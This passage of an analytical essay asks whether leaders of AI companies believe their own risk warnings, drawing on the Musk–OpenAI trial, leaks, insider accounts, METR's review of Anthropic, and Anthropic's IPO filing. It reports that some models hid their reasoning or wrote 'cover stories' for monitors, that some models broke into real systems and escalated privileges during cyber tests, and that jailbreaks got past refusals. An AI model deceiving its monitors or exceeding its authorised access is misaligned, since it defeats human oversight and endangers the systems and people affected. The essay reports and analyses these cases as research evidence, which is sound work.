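Brockman's diary does differ from what he later told Musk, a donor, about the company's structure. In November he wrote in the diary that he and Sutskever truly wanted a B-corp, and in January he emailed Musk that they must "try our best to remain a non-profit." OpenAI says that in the meantime they had decided to see what they could raise as a nonprofit, which would explain the change. His November list of options also put a well-funded nonprofit second. Whatever the reason for the difference, neither statement concerns the danger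 of AI.

Only one remark in the published passages bears on whether a founder believed what he said about AI, and it concerns Musk. The diary records Zilis asking how the nonprofit would raise billions, and notes that Musk would not risk his own money or give up on Mars. If Musk really thought AGI would come first and be "the craziest thing and change everything," the entry continues, "then why not?" The question, which may be Zilis's or Brockman's, compares Musk's spending with his stated beliefs, and that is a good test of sincerity. But Musk had already given millions, and he has long defended a city on Mars as a way to protect humanity from extinction, so putting Mars first did not show that he was indifferent to the danger.

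Both sides chose these passages to argue about promises and control. Neither had much reason to publish an entry in which Brockman wondered whether AI would kill everyone, or one in which he laughed at the idea, even if one existed. That the published excerpts don't mention danger is therefore almost no evidence of what he believed. Musk's lawyers would have wanted to find a damning line from Altman, so the lack of one is stronger evidence.

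### What the witnesses said

At the trial, which began in April 2026 in Oakland, California, Musk and Altman each claimed to care about safety and accused the other of caring about power. Musk presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Altman argued that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI. He said Musk had wanted to control the company and pass that control to his children when he died.

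Their testimony on this point is weak evidence because both had a case to win and it was obvious which answer would help them. The older documents partly support Altman, who told the court, according to OPB, that the co-founders felt no single person should control AGI. Zilis's notes and the September 2017 email show Brockman and Sutskever saying so at the time, against their own interests, and the email supports Altman's claim that he shared their view.

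Other witnesses attacked Altman's honesty. Fortune (2026) reports that Sutskever confirmed writing a memo to the board in 2023 that described a "consistent pattern of lying." In an October 2025 deposition, he had agreed that the memo was 52 pages long and that he sent it only to the independent directors. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, described a pattern of behaviour related to "his honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight. Sutskever later signed a letter supporting Altman's return and said he did so to try to save the company from destruction.

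*Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a video deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Murati said Altman had told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said "no."

If these witnesses are right, an investigator should trust Altman's word less and perhaps begin with a higher suspicion that he exaggerated in 2015. The witnesses had fallen out with him, but all three spoke under oath, and Sutskever wrote his memo long before the trial. Murati's story is the most relevant because it is about safety. A leader who wanted to skip a review presumably did not think the model was very dangerous. But he could still have feared a far more capable AI in the future, and the incident happened years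 after the blog posts. Murati also describes Altman making a product sound safer to a colleague, whereas his early warnings are accused of making AI sound more dangerous to the public.

### The verdict

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-member jury rejected Musk's claims because he had sued after the three-year time limit. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the jurors were unanimous and took less than two hours. Fortune (2026) notes that they did not rule on the merits of his complaint. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the case, saying that a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding.

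According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, Musk claimed that OpenAI and its co-founders had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. Because both claims were filed too late, the jurors did not have to decide whether Microsoft had helped, or whether Musk's attempts to hire away OpenAI's staff should count against him. Altman and Brockman won without a finding that they had kept their promises, and their victory is not evidence that they believed their warnings.

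A full ruling would not have settled that question either. In the Fox case, the outcome legally depended in large part on what the broadcasters privately believed about Dominion. Musk could have won or lost his claim that OpenAI had misused a charity regardless of how much its founders feared AI. The lawyers on both sides therefore had far more reason to ask the founders about control and money than about how likely they thought a catastrophe was. If the unpublished parts of Brockman's diary include an entry on that subject, it would be better evidence than anything either side has released.

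## What do leaks and insiders reveal about risk beliefs at AI companies now?

Nearly all of the OpenAI founders' published emails are from 2015 to 2018. To learn what people at AI companies believe today, outsiders depend on anonymous interviews, resignations, leaked memos, remembered conversations and an arrangement under which Anthropic let an outside group study its internal data. In this newer evidence, people were generally at least as alarmed in private as the companies were in public. That counts only slightly against deliberate exaggeration, since much of the evidence comes from people who spoke up because they were worried.

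| Evidence | Whose view? | Private alarm compared with public alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous interviews, November 2026 | Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic | Higher about current models |
| A resignation and colleagues' posts, September 2026 | Anthropic staff | Equal, by their own account |
| Leaked memo on Gulf investment, July 2025 | Dario Amodei | Equal about dictators, nothing on extinction |
| Remark about a bunker, 2023 | Ilya Sutskever | Equal or higher, if reported accurately |
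| Unpublished version of a risk report, August 2026 | Anthropic | Slightly higher |

### Anonymous staff

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November 2026, cites more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic. It reports that many employees no longer believe the companies' strongest unreleased models can be released safely. Sources said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or written a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought these problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

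The companies' leaders had already said alarming things in public. Sam Altman had praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Anthropic's alignment lead, Evan Hubinger, had written in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe." Staff and leaders therefore agreed about where the technology was heading. Staff went further on one point, suggesting that some existing models might be too dangerous ever to sell.

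Neither company disputed this in the replies Mills quotes. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back "even when it costs us."

The story is weak evidence about whether Altman and Amodei believe their own warnings. If they were exaggerating, they would still employ people who sincerely feared AI, and their warnings might have attracted such people. A reporter could probably have found two dozen worried sources either way.

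Several employees told Mills that executives had become out of touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profit before safety. This detail favours the critics, because an executive who warns the public of catastrophe but seems relaxed to his own researchers might be exaggerating. But the employees may have been judging the executives' decisions rather than their beliefs, and an executive who fears a rival's AI may release his own quickly for that reason.

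### Coxon and his colleagues

Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic made the sincerity of these warnings a national issue, had spent three years in AI research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes." He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no rival would behave as responsibly.

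Coxon accused both companies of acting irresponsibly but said that the fear was real, when he could easily have claimed that Anthropic's leaders did not believe their own warnings. His testimony is useful because he had just broken with the company, though he shares its view of the danger and would want the public to take it seriously.

Two current employees then backed him. Hubinger wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10 percent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another of the company's research teams, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

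If Marks is right, his remark is the most relevant of these statements, since the critics mainly accuse the people at the top. But it is hard to reconcile with the complaint that executives are out of touch. Both could be true if Marks meant senior researchers and the anonymous employees meant business executives, or if conditions at the companies changed between September and November. Neither account reports anything a named executive said in private.

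The three men's posts are also public statements about their private beliefs, not private records. An investigator would learn more from messages in which Hubinger discussed the same 10 percent figure with colleagues before anyone asked him to defend it.

### Leaked memos and the bunker

In July 2025 *Wired* published a Slack message from Amodei to Anthropic's staff explaining why the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that the deals would probably enrich dictators and said he was not thrilled about it. But he thought staying at the frontier would be much harder without the money, and wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

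Amodei had argued publicly that democracies should keep the lead in AI so that autocrats could not use it to dominate others. His message to staff shows that he was prepared to compromise over that danger, and critics reasonably called this hypocritical. But he described the problem in much the same terms as he had in public, so the message does not show that he doubted the danger. He did have a reason to sound troubled, since he was writing to employees who cared about the issue and might have objected. The published message does not discuss extinction.

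In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and OpenAI signed its own contract with the Pentagon. The Information later obtained a leaked memo in which Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were largely "safety theater." He later apologised for the memo's tone. He was ruder about a competitor in private than he had been in public, but his objections to these uses of AI were the same.

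The best-known private remark comes from *Empire of AI*, a 2025 book by the journalist Karen Hao. She reports that in the summer of 2023, Sutskever told a group of new researchers at OpenAI what they would do once they were all in the bunker. When one asked what he meant, he replied, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." He added that going into it would be optional.

Hao's account of Sutskever's remark relies on the memory of a researcher who was there, and she published it about two years after he spoke. Two other sources told her that he often talked about a bunker, so the researcher probably didn't invent or mishear the remark. A joke is harder to rule out, particularly since he said the bunker was optional.

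According to Hao, Sutskever expected governments to want AGI so badly that the scientists who built it would need protection. That is a fear of other people more than of AGI itself, and a bunker would be little use against an AI able to kill everyone. That same summer, he co-wrote an OpenAI announcement saying that superintelligence could lead to human extinction. His private remark was stranger, but it does not clearly show that he was more afraid than he said in public. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that he secretly thought AGI was harmless or far away.

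### How representative are the insiders?

Worried employees are more likely than calm ones to resign in public or call a reporter. If OpenAI and Anthropic had 8,000 employees between them, two dozen people doing so would be 0.3 percent of the staff. In February 2026, after a group of departures and warnings, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* noted that most people at these companies were still confident they could steer the technology without serious harm to society. One OpenAI employee had written that week, "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing," which implies that he had worked there for some time without feeling it.

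By July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a letter calling for ways to deliberately slow automated AI development, according to Nolan. These signatures are better evidence of widespread concern than a few anonymous interviews are. But the signatories were self-selected, and someone can want a way to slow down as a precaution without expecting a disaster.

Critics also point out that employees own shares and may gain if the public thinks their product is immensely powerful. Anthropic was preparing to go public when Coxon resigned. The anonymous staff said the unreleased models were far stronger than anything on sale, which could appeal to investors.

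But they also said that the companies might never be able to sell those models, which is poor advertising, as is Hubinger's public statement that his employer had no plan for its most important safety problem. The Information reported that some Anthropic investors wanted Amodei to curb his talk of doom, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. Another investor told Axios that the warnings were credible, so the company's investors evidently disagreed about whether fear was good for business.

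A leak can also serve as publicity. Huamani (2026), in *'Gambling with our lives'*, reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, a larger audience than most advertising campaigns could buy. But the posts also led Senator Bernie Sanders to promise a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. If Anthropic had planned the episode to help its share sale, it took a considerable risk. The leaked Gulf memo is even less likely to have been planned as publicity, because it embarrassed the company on a subject where it claimed high principles.

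The objection that alarm may be the norm inside these companies is harder to answer. Anthropic has presented itself as the safety-minded AI company since its founders left OpenAI, so an employee who thinks the danger is overblown may keep quiet, as Timur Kuran's theory of preference falsification would predict. Marks's observation about seniority fits this explanation as well as his own. A company that promotes people who share its concerns will end up with concerned senior staff, whatever they have seen in its laboratories.

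However, people outside the companies give some of the same answers. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5 percent, or 10 percent when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Most of those researchers did not work at Anthropic and had no need to please its management. Hubinger's estimate of "greater than" 10 percent within ten years is higher, but not so extreme that only social pressure could explain it.

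### What employees are free to say

Contracts also affect which private views reach the public. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. After the news site Vox revealed these non-disparagement terms, Altman said he was embarrassed by them and the company released most former employees from the promise. Anthropic, which had used similar terms in some severance agreements, said in July 2024 that it would not enforce them.

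In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, signed an open letter about these restrictions. *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public* (Burga, 2024) described the letter as a warning about the dangers of advanced AI. The signatories wrote that the companies knew a good deal about the risks of their systems and had little obligation to share it. They asked the companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism, set up anonymous channels for reporting concerns, and not punish people who went public after other channels had failed. They were complaining that the companies understated the risks, whereas Jensen Huang and David Sacks allege exaggeration.

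A ban on criticism suppresses both kinds of disclosure. A former employee would have broken the promise by writing either that Altman was ignoring a danger or that he laughed about it in private. Like the censor in the example of the public works director, the bans therefore make silence nearly worthless as evidence. Silence has been somewhat better evidence since 2024, but ordinary confidentiality agreements still bind employees, which is one reason Axios's sources would want to stay anonymous.

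Newer laws make it easier to report danger. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids the developers of the most powerful models from punishing employees who report that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks, and it covers reports to the authorities and to certain colleagues, but not to journalists.

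This law would less easily protect someone who found a message in which the chief executive mocked his own warnings. She could not claim that the message revealed a danger, so she would have to argue that it showed the company had broken the law's separate ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Because legal protection favours alarming disclosures, an investigator should expect to see more worried insiders than sceptical ones, even if the companies employed equal numbers of both.

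### METR's comparison at Anthropic

The best comparison so far of private and public statements at an AI company did not depend on a leak. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its own models. It also shared a fuller, private version with METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, which allowed METR to compare the two.

The two versions differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If each AI model helps build a better one, progress may become too fast for anyone to check the results. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered that estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but then added that "it seems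 plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra (2026) summarises in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. A reader of the public report would have concluded that Anthropic was below that speed, but the private report showed that it might not be.

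In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR calculated from figures in the private version of the report that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two."

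This is close to a controlled comparison, because the two versions have the same author, date and subject, and an outsider read both. METR could have found that the private version was calmer, a result that a worried leaker would have had little reason to publish. But Anthropic knew that outside reviewers would read the private version, which may have encouraged its staff to include every qualification.

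By the definition used here, the public version is a mild understatement. Both versions put the best guess below two, so Anthropic did not hide its estimate, but it left out its doubt. Sincere people often drop caveats in public, but this one concerned whether the company had reached a threshold in its own rules, so brevity is a weaker excuse for omitting it.

The rest of the August report was more forthcoming. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend, from "very low" to "low." The company also admitted it was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model than in earlier ones, because its tests no longer captured improvements in ability. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had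 disclosed some rather alarming information it did not have to reveal. His judgment assumed that the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it."

The result also depends on which public text is used, as with OpenAI's launch post and Altman's blog. Brinsa notes that in September Amodei published an essay that put AI's role in building the next generation of AI first among his concerns. Compared with that essay, Anthropic's private estimate in August does not look like understatement.

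#### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR also made a longer study of the acceleration itself. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied computing power, staff numbers, internal use of AI and test scores for unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models.

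Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR's main analysis of test scores gave 1.9, and other reasonable calculations gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

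These figures are for October and cannot show that the August report was wrong when Anthropic wrote it, because the pace may have changed since then. The evidence of understatement is the difference between the two August versions. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report, thinks it shows that Anthropic had crossed its threshold by November.

The study also found private, informal Slack polls in which employees, voting with emoji, said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This number and the public "not yet by a factor of 2" measure different things, so the large gap between them is not necessarily a contradiction. A researcher may write code 12 times faster and still have to wait days for a computer to test it. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

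METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. It still thought readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

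It seems unlikely that the redactions mainly hide evidence of a smaller acceleration than METR thought, because METR chose its own conclusions after seeing everything that was later removed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) infers that the full evidence makes a stronger case than the published part, but METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but stressed that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

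Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which counts against the suspicion that METR, which exists to look for dangerous abilities in AI, found what it expected. He was surprised that the team hadn't expected it, because insiders had been saying publicly for some time that progress was speeding up. On this one subject, outsiders were able to confirm that the insiders had private information to match their public alarm.

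In May, METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report, with access to some unpublished material. It agreed that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the evidence presented inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no." This mistake made the model look less capable than the survey showed, whereas a company trying to frighten people would want it to look more capable. Because only one answer was involved, carelessness is the most likely cause.

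In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report using only the internal version. Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the process. The right of veto could still create a selection effect, because the public would see only the reviews that the company allowed, so a lack of harsh reviews would not be reassuring.

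### The missing dismissal

No leaked memo, message or recording appears to show the head of an AI company privately dismissing a danger he stressed in public. The closest evidence is Brockman's confident forecast in 2018 that OpenAI would broadly solve safety within three years, and the anonymous complaint that executives are out of touch. But Brockman was reassuring a donor, and the complaint quotes no executive.

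This absence of private signs of disbelief would be stronger evidence if a hostile party had searched for them. Musk's lawyers had the power and motive to look through OpenAI's files, but no opponent is known to have searched Amodei's private messages. METR had wide access at Anthropic, but it was studying the speed of research and had no reason to check whether staff privately dismissed the risks.

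Suppose a leader who is exaggerating has a 10 percent chance of having had a damning message leak by now. For a sincere leader the chance is 1 percent, since he might also have written something that looked damning. An investigator who first put the probability of exaggeration at 20 percent should lower it only to about 18.5 percent after learning that no such message has leaked.

A subpoena would be more informative. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wants legislators to see METR's full report and everything else the company and Amodei know. The unredacted report would reveal more about how fast AI is improving. To test whether Amodei believes his warnings, Congress would also have to ask for what he has written to his co-founders about the chance of catastrophe.

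## Do AI companies tell governments and investors what they tell the public?

AI companies regularly lobby officials who can restrict their products, ask investors for money and answer investigators who can take them to court. These audiences can punish some kinds of dishonesty, so records of what companies tell them are worth comparing with the companies' public warnings. But companies also have new reasons to slant what they tell these audiences, since they want regulators to see their products as safe and investors to see them as profitable.

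In the records now public, companies sound calmer about their own products than their chief executives do about AI in general. No company in these records tells an official or an investor that the danger is imaginary. The contrast mostly shows self-interest, which people who sincerely fear AI can have too.

### OpenAI in Brussels

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee, "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong" (CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT*). According to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*, he called government intervention "critical" and proposed requiring licences and tests before companies release AI models. He then toured world capitals, repeating that AI needed global regulation.

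OpenAI had been less enthusiastic in private about the European Union's draft AI Act. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, published a seven-page white paper that the company had sent to European officials in September 2022. The draft law reserved its strictest requirements, such as human oversight, for "high-risk" systems, and OpenAI feared that all its general-purpose models would fall into that category by default. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," the company wrote of ChatGPT's predecessor, but it conceded that people could use the model for high-risk purposes.

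The company also asked officials to scrap an amendment covering AI that produces text or images people might mistake for human work. It wanted exemptions for some uses in schools and hiring, such as drafting exam questions that a teacher would then check. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not contain the amendment and instead gave the makers of powerful general-purpose models a shorter list of duties. Daniel Leufer, an analyst at the campaign group Access Now, summed up the white paper as "trust us to self-regulate."

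The white paper and Altman's testimony are hard to compare. They are eight months apart, and OpenAI released both ChatGPT and GPT-4 in between. Altman was speaking for himself as well as the company, while the white paper doesn't show what he personally thought. The claims also differ. "High-risk" was a legal category that depended largely on how people used a system, whereas Altman told the Senate he was worried about "increasingly powerful models." Someone could believe that much more powerful models might kill thousands of people and still object to a law that classed their company's existing systems as high-risk.

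The paper conflicts more directly with Altman's 2015 promise to Elon Musk that their lab would "aggressively support all regulation." By 2022 OpenAI did not support all of it. Either Altman had changed his mind or he had told Musk what Musk wanted to hear.

Perrigo also obtained the European Commission's notes of two meetings with OpenAI. At the first, in June 2022, the company's staff worried that officials would classify too many systems as high-risk. A Commission source said the staff acknowledged the risks but "did not tell us what good regulation should look like." At the second, on 31 March 2023, the company said it could adjust its models to refuse requests for information on making dangerous substances. Users could often get around such refusals with carefully worded prompts, known as jailbreaks, as OpenAI had admitted in its GPT-4 technical report earlier that month.

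The March meeting was less than seven weeks before Altman's testimony, so the dates match better. If the Commission's note is complete, OpenAI gave officials a more reassuring picture than it had given researchers, which would be understatement. But an official's short summary of a product demonstration could easily have left out a caveat.

### State and federal rules in the United States

Companies have since taken positions on several American proposals. The best known is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to test for catastrophic dangers and write safety plans. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law that requires transparency and protects some whistleblowers.

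| Proposal | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Opposed it and preferred federal rules | Asked for changes, then said its benefits "likely outweigh its costs" |
| SB 53, 2025 | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead | Endorsed it |
| Blocking state AI laws, 2025 | Asked the White House for relief from state rules | Opposed a ten-year ban on them |

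A company that warns of danger but opposes a safety law may not believe its own warning, or it may believe the warning but think the law is a bad remedy or not want to bear the cost. SB 1047 is a useful test because companies with different public views of the danger responded to it. In May 2023, Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, openly ridiculed such fears. OpenAI, Google and Meta all objected to the bill. If companies oppose a rule whether or not they have publicly expressed alarm, their opposition is weak evidence of what they believe.

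The reasons they gave are slightly more informative. In its letter to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate the most advanced models because they affect national security, and it did not dismiss the danger. But OpenAI expected people outside the senator's office to read the letter, so it could hardly have contradicted its well-known warnings about AI. Notes of what its lobbyists said in the senator's office would be better evidence.

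An investigator can also check whether a company supports the alternative it claims to prefer. OpenAI does poorly on this test. When the White House asked for ideas for an AI plan in March 2025, the company proposed a voluntary arrangement with the federal government that would shield developers from state laws. That May, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI, although he had proposed licences himself two years earlier. His position had shifted again by June 2026, when he and his chief scientist called for an international body with the power to slow AI development, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*.

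Altman may have changed his mind about regulation, or adapted to a new president who disliked it. Neither would show that he doubted the danger. The changes suggest that his views on regulation are weak evidence of how much he fears AI, because they changed with the politics while his public warnings continued.

Anthropic has been more consistent, but some of its support for regulation committed it to little change. When it endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would formalise practices that it and other leading developers already followed. On SB 1047, it had asked legislators to drop a proposed state agency and to stop the state from penalising companies before any harm had occurred. A company terrified of an irreversible disaster might be expected to welcome such early penalties. Anthropic argued that safety research was too immature for officials to prescribe the right precautions, which is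 reasonable but also convenient for the company. The request also counts against David Sacks's claim that Anthropic is pursuing regulatory capture, since a company doing so would have little reason to ask for weaker rules.

Musk's support for SB 1047 is slightly stronger evidence of belief, because the bill would have covered his own company, xAI. He said it was a tough call that would upset some people. But xAI was then behind its rivals, and a rule that slowed everyone might have helped it catch up.

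### Microsoft's "Thoughts on OpenAI"

Records written for investors tend to concern money more than danger. On 12 June 2019, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, sent an email titled "Thoughts on OpenAI" to the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and to Bill Gates. Scott admitted that he had once dismissed the AI work of OpenAI and Google. He had become "very, very worried" after comparing Google's ability to train models with Microsoft's, and he thought Microsoft was several years behind. Nadella forwarded the email to the finance chief, saying it explained why he wanted to go ahead.

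Less than six weeks later, Microsoft announced that it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI. In the announcement, Nadella spoke of solving the world's most pressing problems and making AI available to everyone, "while always keeping AI safety front and center," but did not mention that Microsoft was behind Google.

The dates are close, and Nadella endorsed Scott's reasoning in his covering note, which largely solves the problem of matching the speakers. The email therefore shows that fear of Google was an important motive that Microsoft left out of its announcement. In Mearsheimer's terms this is concealment, of a kind common in business, since few companies admit in a deal announcement that they have fallen behind.

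However, Scott was worried about a competitor, not about AI. Much of his email is blacked out, and in the readable part he doesn't discuss whether AI is dangerous, so the email can't show that Nadella's remark about safety was insincere. The email became public in 2024 through the Justice Department's antitrust case against Google, where the lawyers wanted evidence about competition and had no reason to look for private views on safety.

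### Anthropic's prospectus

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the filing a company must make with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it first sells shares to the public. The filing is public, but it differs from a speech or a blog post because investors can sue over it. The State of AI, a website about the industry, had argued in September that Anthropic risked little by talking about extinction until it had to describe it in a filing signed by its officers and directors.

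Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page IPO filing. SpaceX's filing had 38 pages of them. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts Anthropic's section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing.

#### How the law affects the wording

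Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue if the company's filing misstates or omits an important fact. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, and the company has almost no defence if the filing was misleading. Directors and banks can escape liability by showing that they investigated carefully. Everyone involved therefore has a strong reason to check each sentence.

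The same law gives companies a reason to list every danger they can think of. Investors will sue if the shares collapse because of a danger the filing left out, but hardly anyone will complain about a listed danger that never arrives, because nobody has lost money. Jay Ritter, a professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. A filing is therefore better evidence that a company isn't hiding dangers than that it isn't inventing them.

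Anthropic's lawyers would have found it especially hard to leave human extinction out of the filing after Amodei and his staff had spent years talking about it. Suppose 95 percent of sincere companies in this position would mention extinction, and 90 percent of insincere ones. An investigator who had put the chance of deliberate exaggeration at 20 percent should lower it only to about 19 percent after reading the filing.

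#### What the filing says about catastrophe

Nolan (2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*) and Ortutay quote the most important passages. The table lists these passages beside what people at Anthropic have said elsewhere.

| Subject | Elsewhere in public | In the filing |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent | Advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
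| Loss of control | Amodei, September 2026: within 6 to 12 months AI could lead a swarm of agents able to take over the internet | AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" |
| Safety methods | Evan Hubinger, September 2026: there is no plan yet for making superintelligence safe | The company's ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline" |

The filing describes the same dangers but in vaguer terms. The extinction passage gives no probability and presents the danger as a concern of some people, including people "within our organization." That statement would be true even if Hubinger were the only worried person at Anthropic.

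The choice of words matters legally. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled in a case about the pharmacy company Omnicare that an opinion in such a filing is a false statement if the speaker does not hold it, but a sincere opinion is not false just because it turns out to be wrong. If Anthropic had written that its directors believed AI might kill everyone, a court could in principle have had to decide whether they believed it. Anthropic avoided making that claim by reporting a concern instead.

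Readers disagreed about whether the filing was alarming. Mills called it "unusually candid." In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought that Anthropic was trying to sound as much like a normal company as possible and was "downplaying the danger quite a lot." They were using different standards, as the filing is extreme compared with Meta's but mild compared with Amodei's essays.

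The difference in tone is almost useless as evidence of what Amodei believes. A critic could argue that he became vague once he had to sign a statement he could be sued over, which suggests he doubts his own figures. But a sincere person would probably have done the same. A number would have given shareholders something to sue over without protecting the company any better than the vague sentence did, and it might have frightened buyers.

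Anthropic's IPO prospectus counts somewhat against the theory that talk of doom is mainly a way to attract investors. It was the company's most important sales document, so if talk of extinction helped to sell shares, the company had good reason to dwell on it. Instead, the filing mostly describes disasters in terms of damage to the business. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that it gives little space to the risks to everyone else. The filing has this focus largely because the SEC requires a company to explain the dangers to people who buy its shares. Ortutay, however, sees AI's enormous risk, combined with its enormous potential, as the company's main selling point, and the founders' letter to investors raises both.

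The filing's specific admissions are more useful than its general warnings. According to Mills, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one incident, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, then collected more passwords and changed settings. The company said it found no sign that the models were pursuing goals of their own. Investigators can check an account like this against computer logs, and inventing it would have been risky and bad for business. The account shows that Anthropic had concrete reasons for concern about its models, though an executive could know about the break-ins and still think the idea of AI causing human extinction is absurd.

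#### Earlier drafts

The companies' earlier drafts and their correspondence with the SEC may reveal more than the final filings. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft to the SEC on 1 June 2026, The Next Web reports, and OpenAI submitted its own a week later. A company that files confidentially normally has to release its drafts before it starts promoting the shares, and the SEC usually publishes its correspondence with the company some weeks after the offering.

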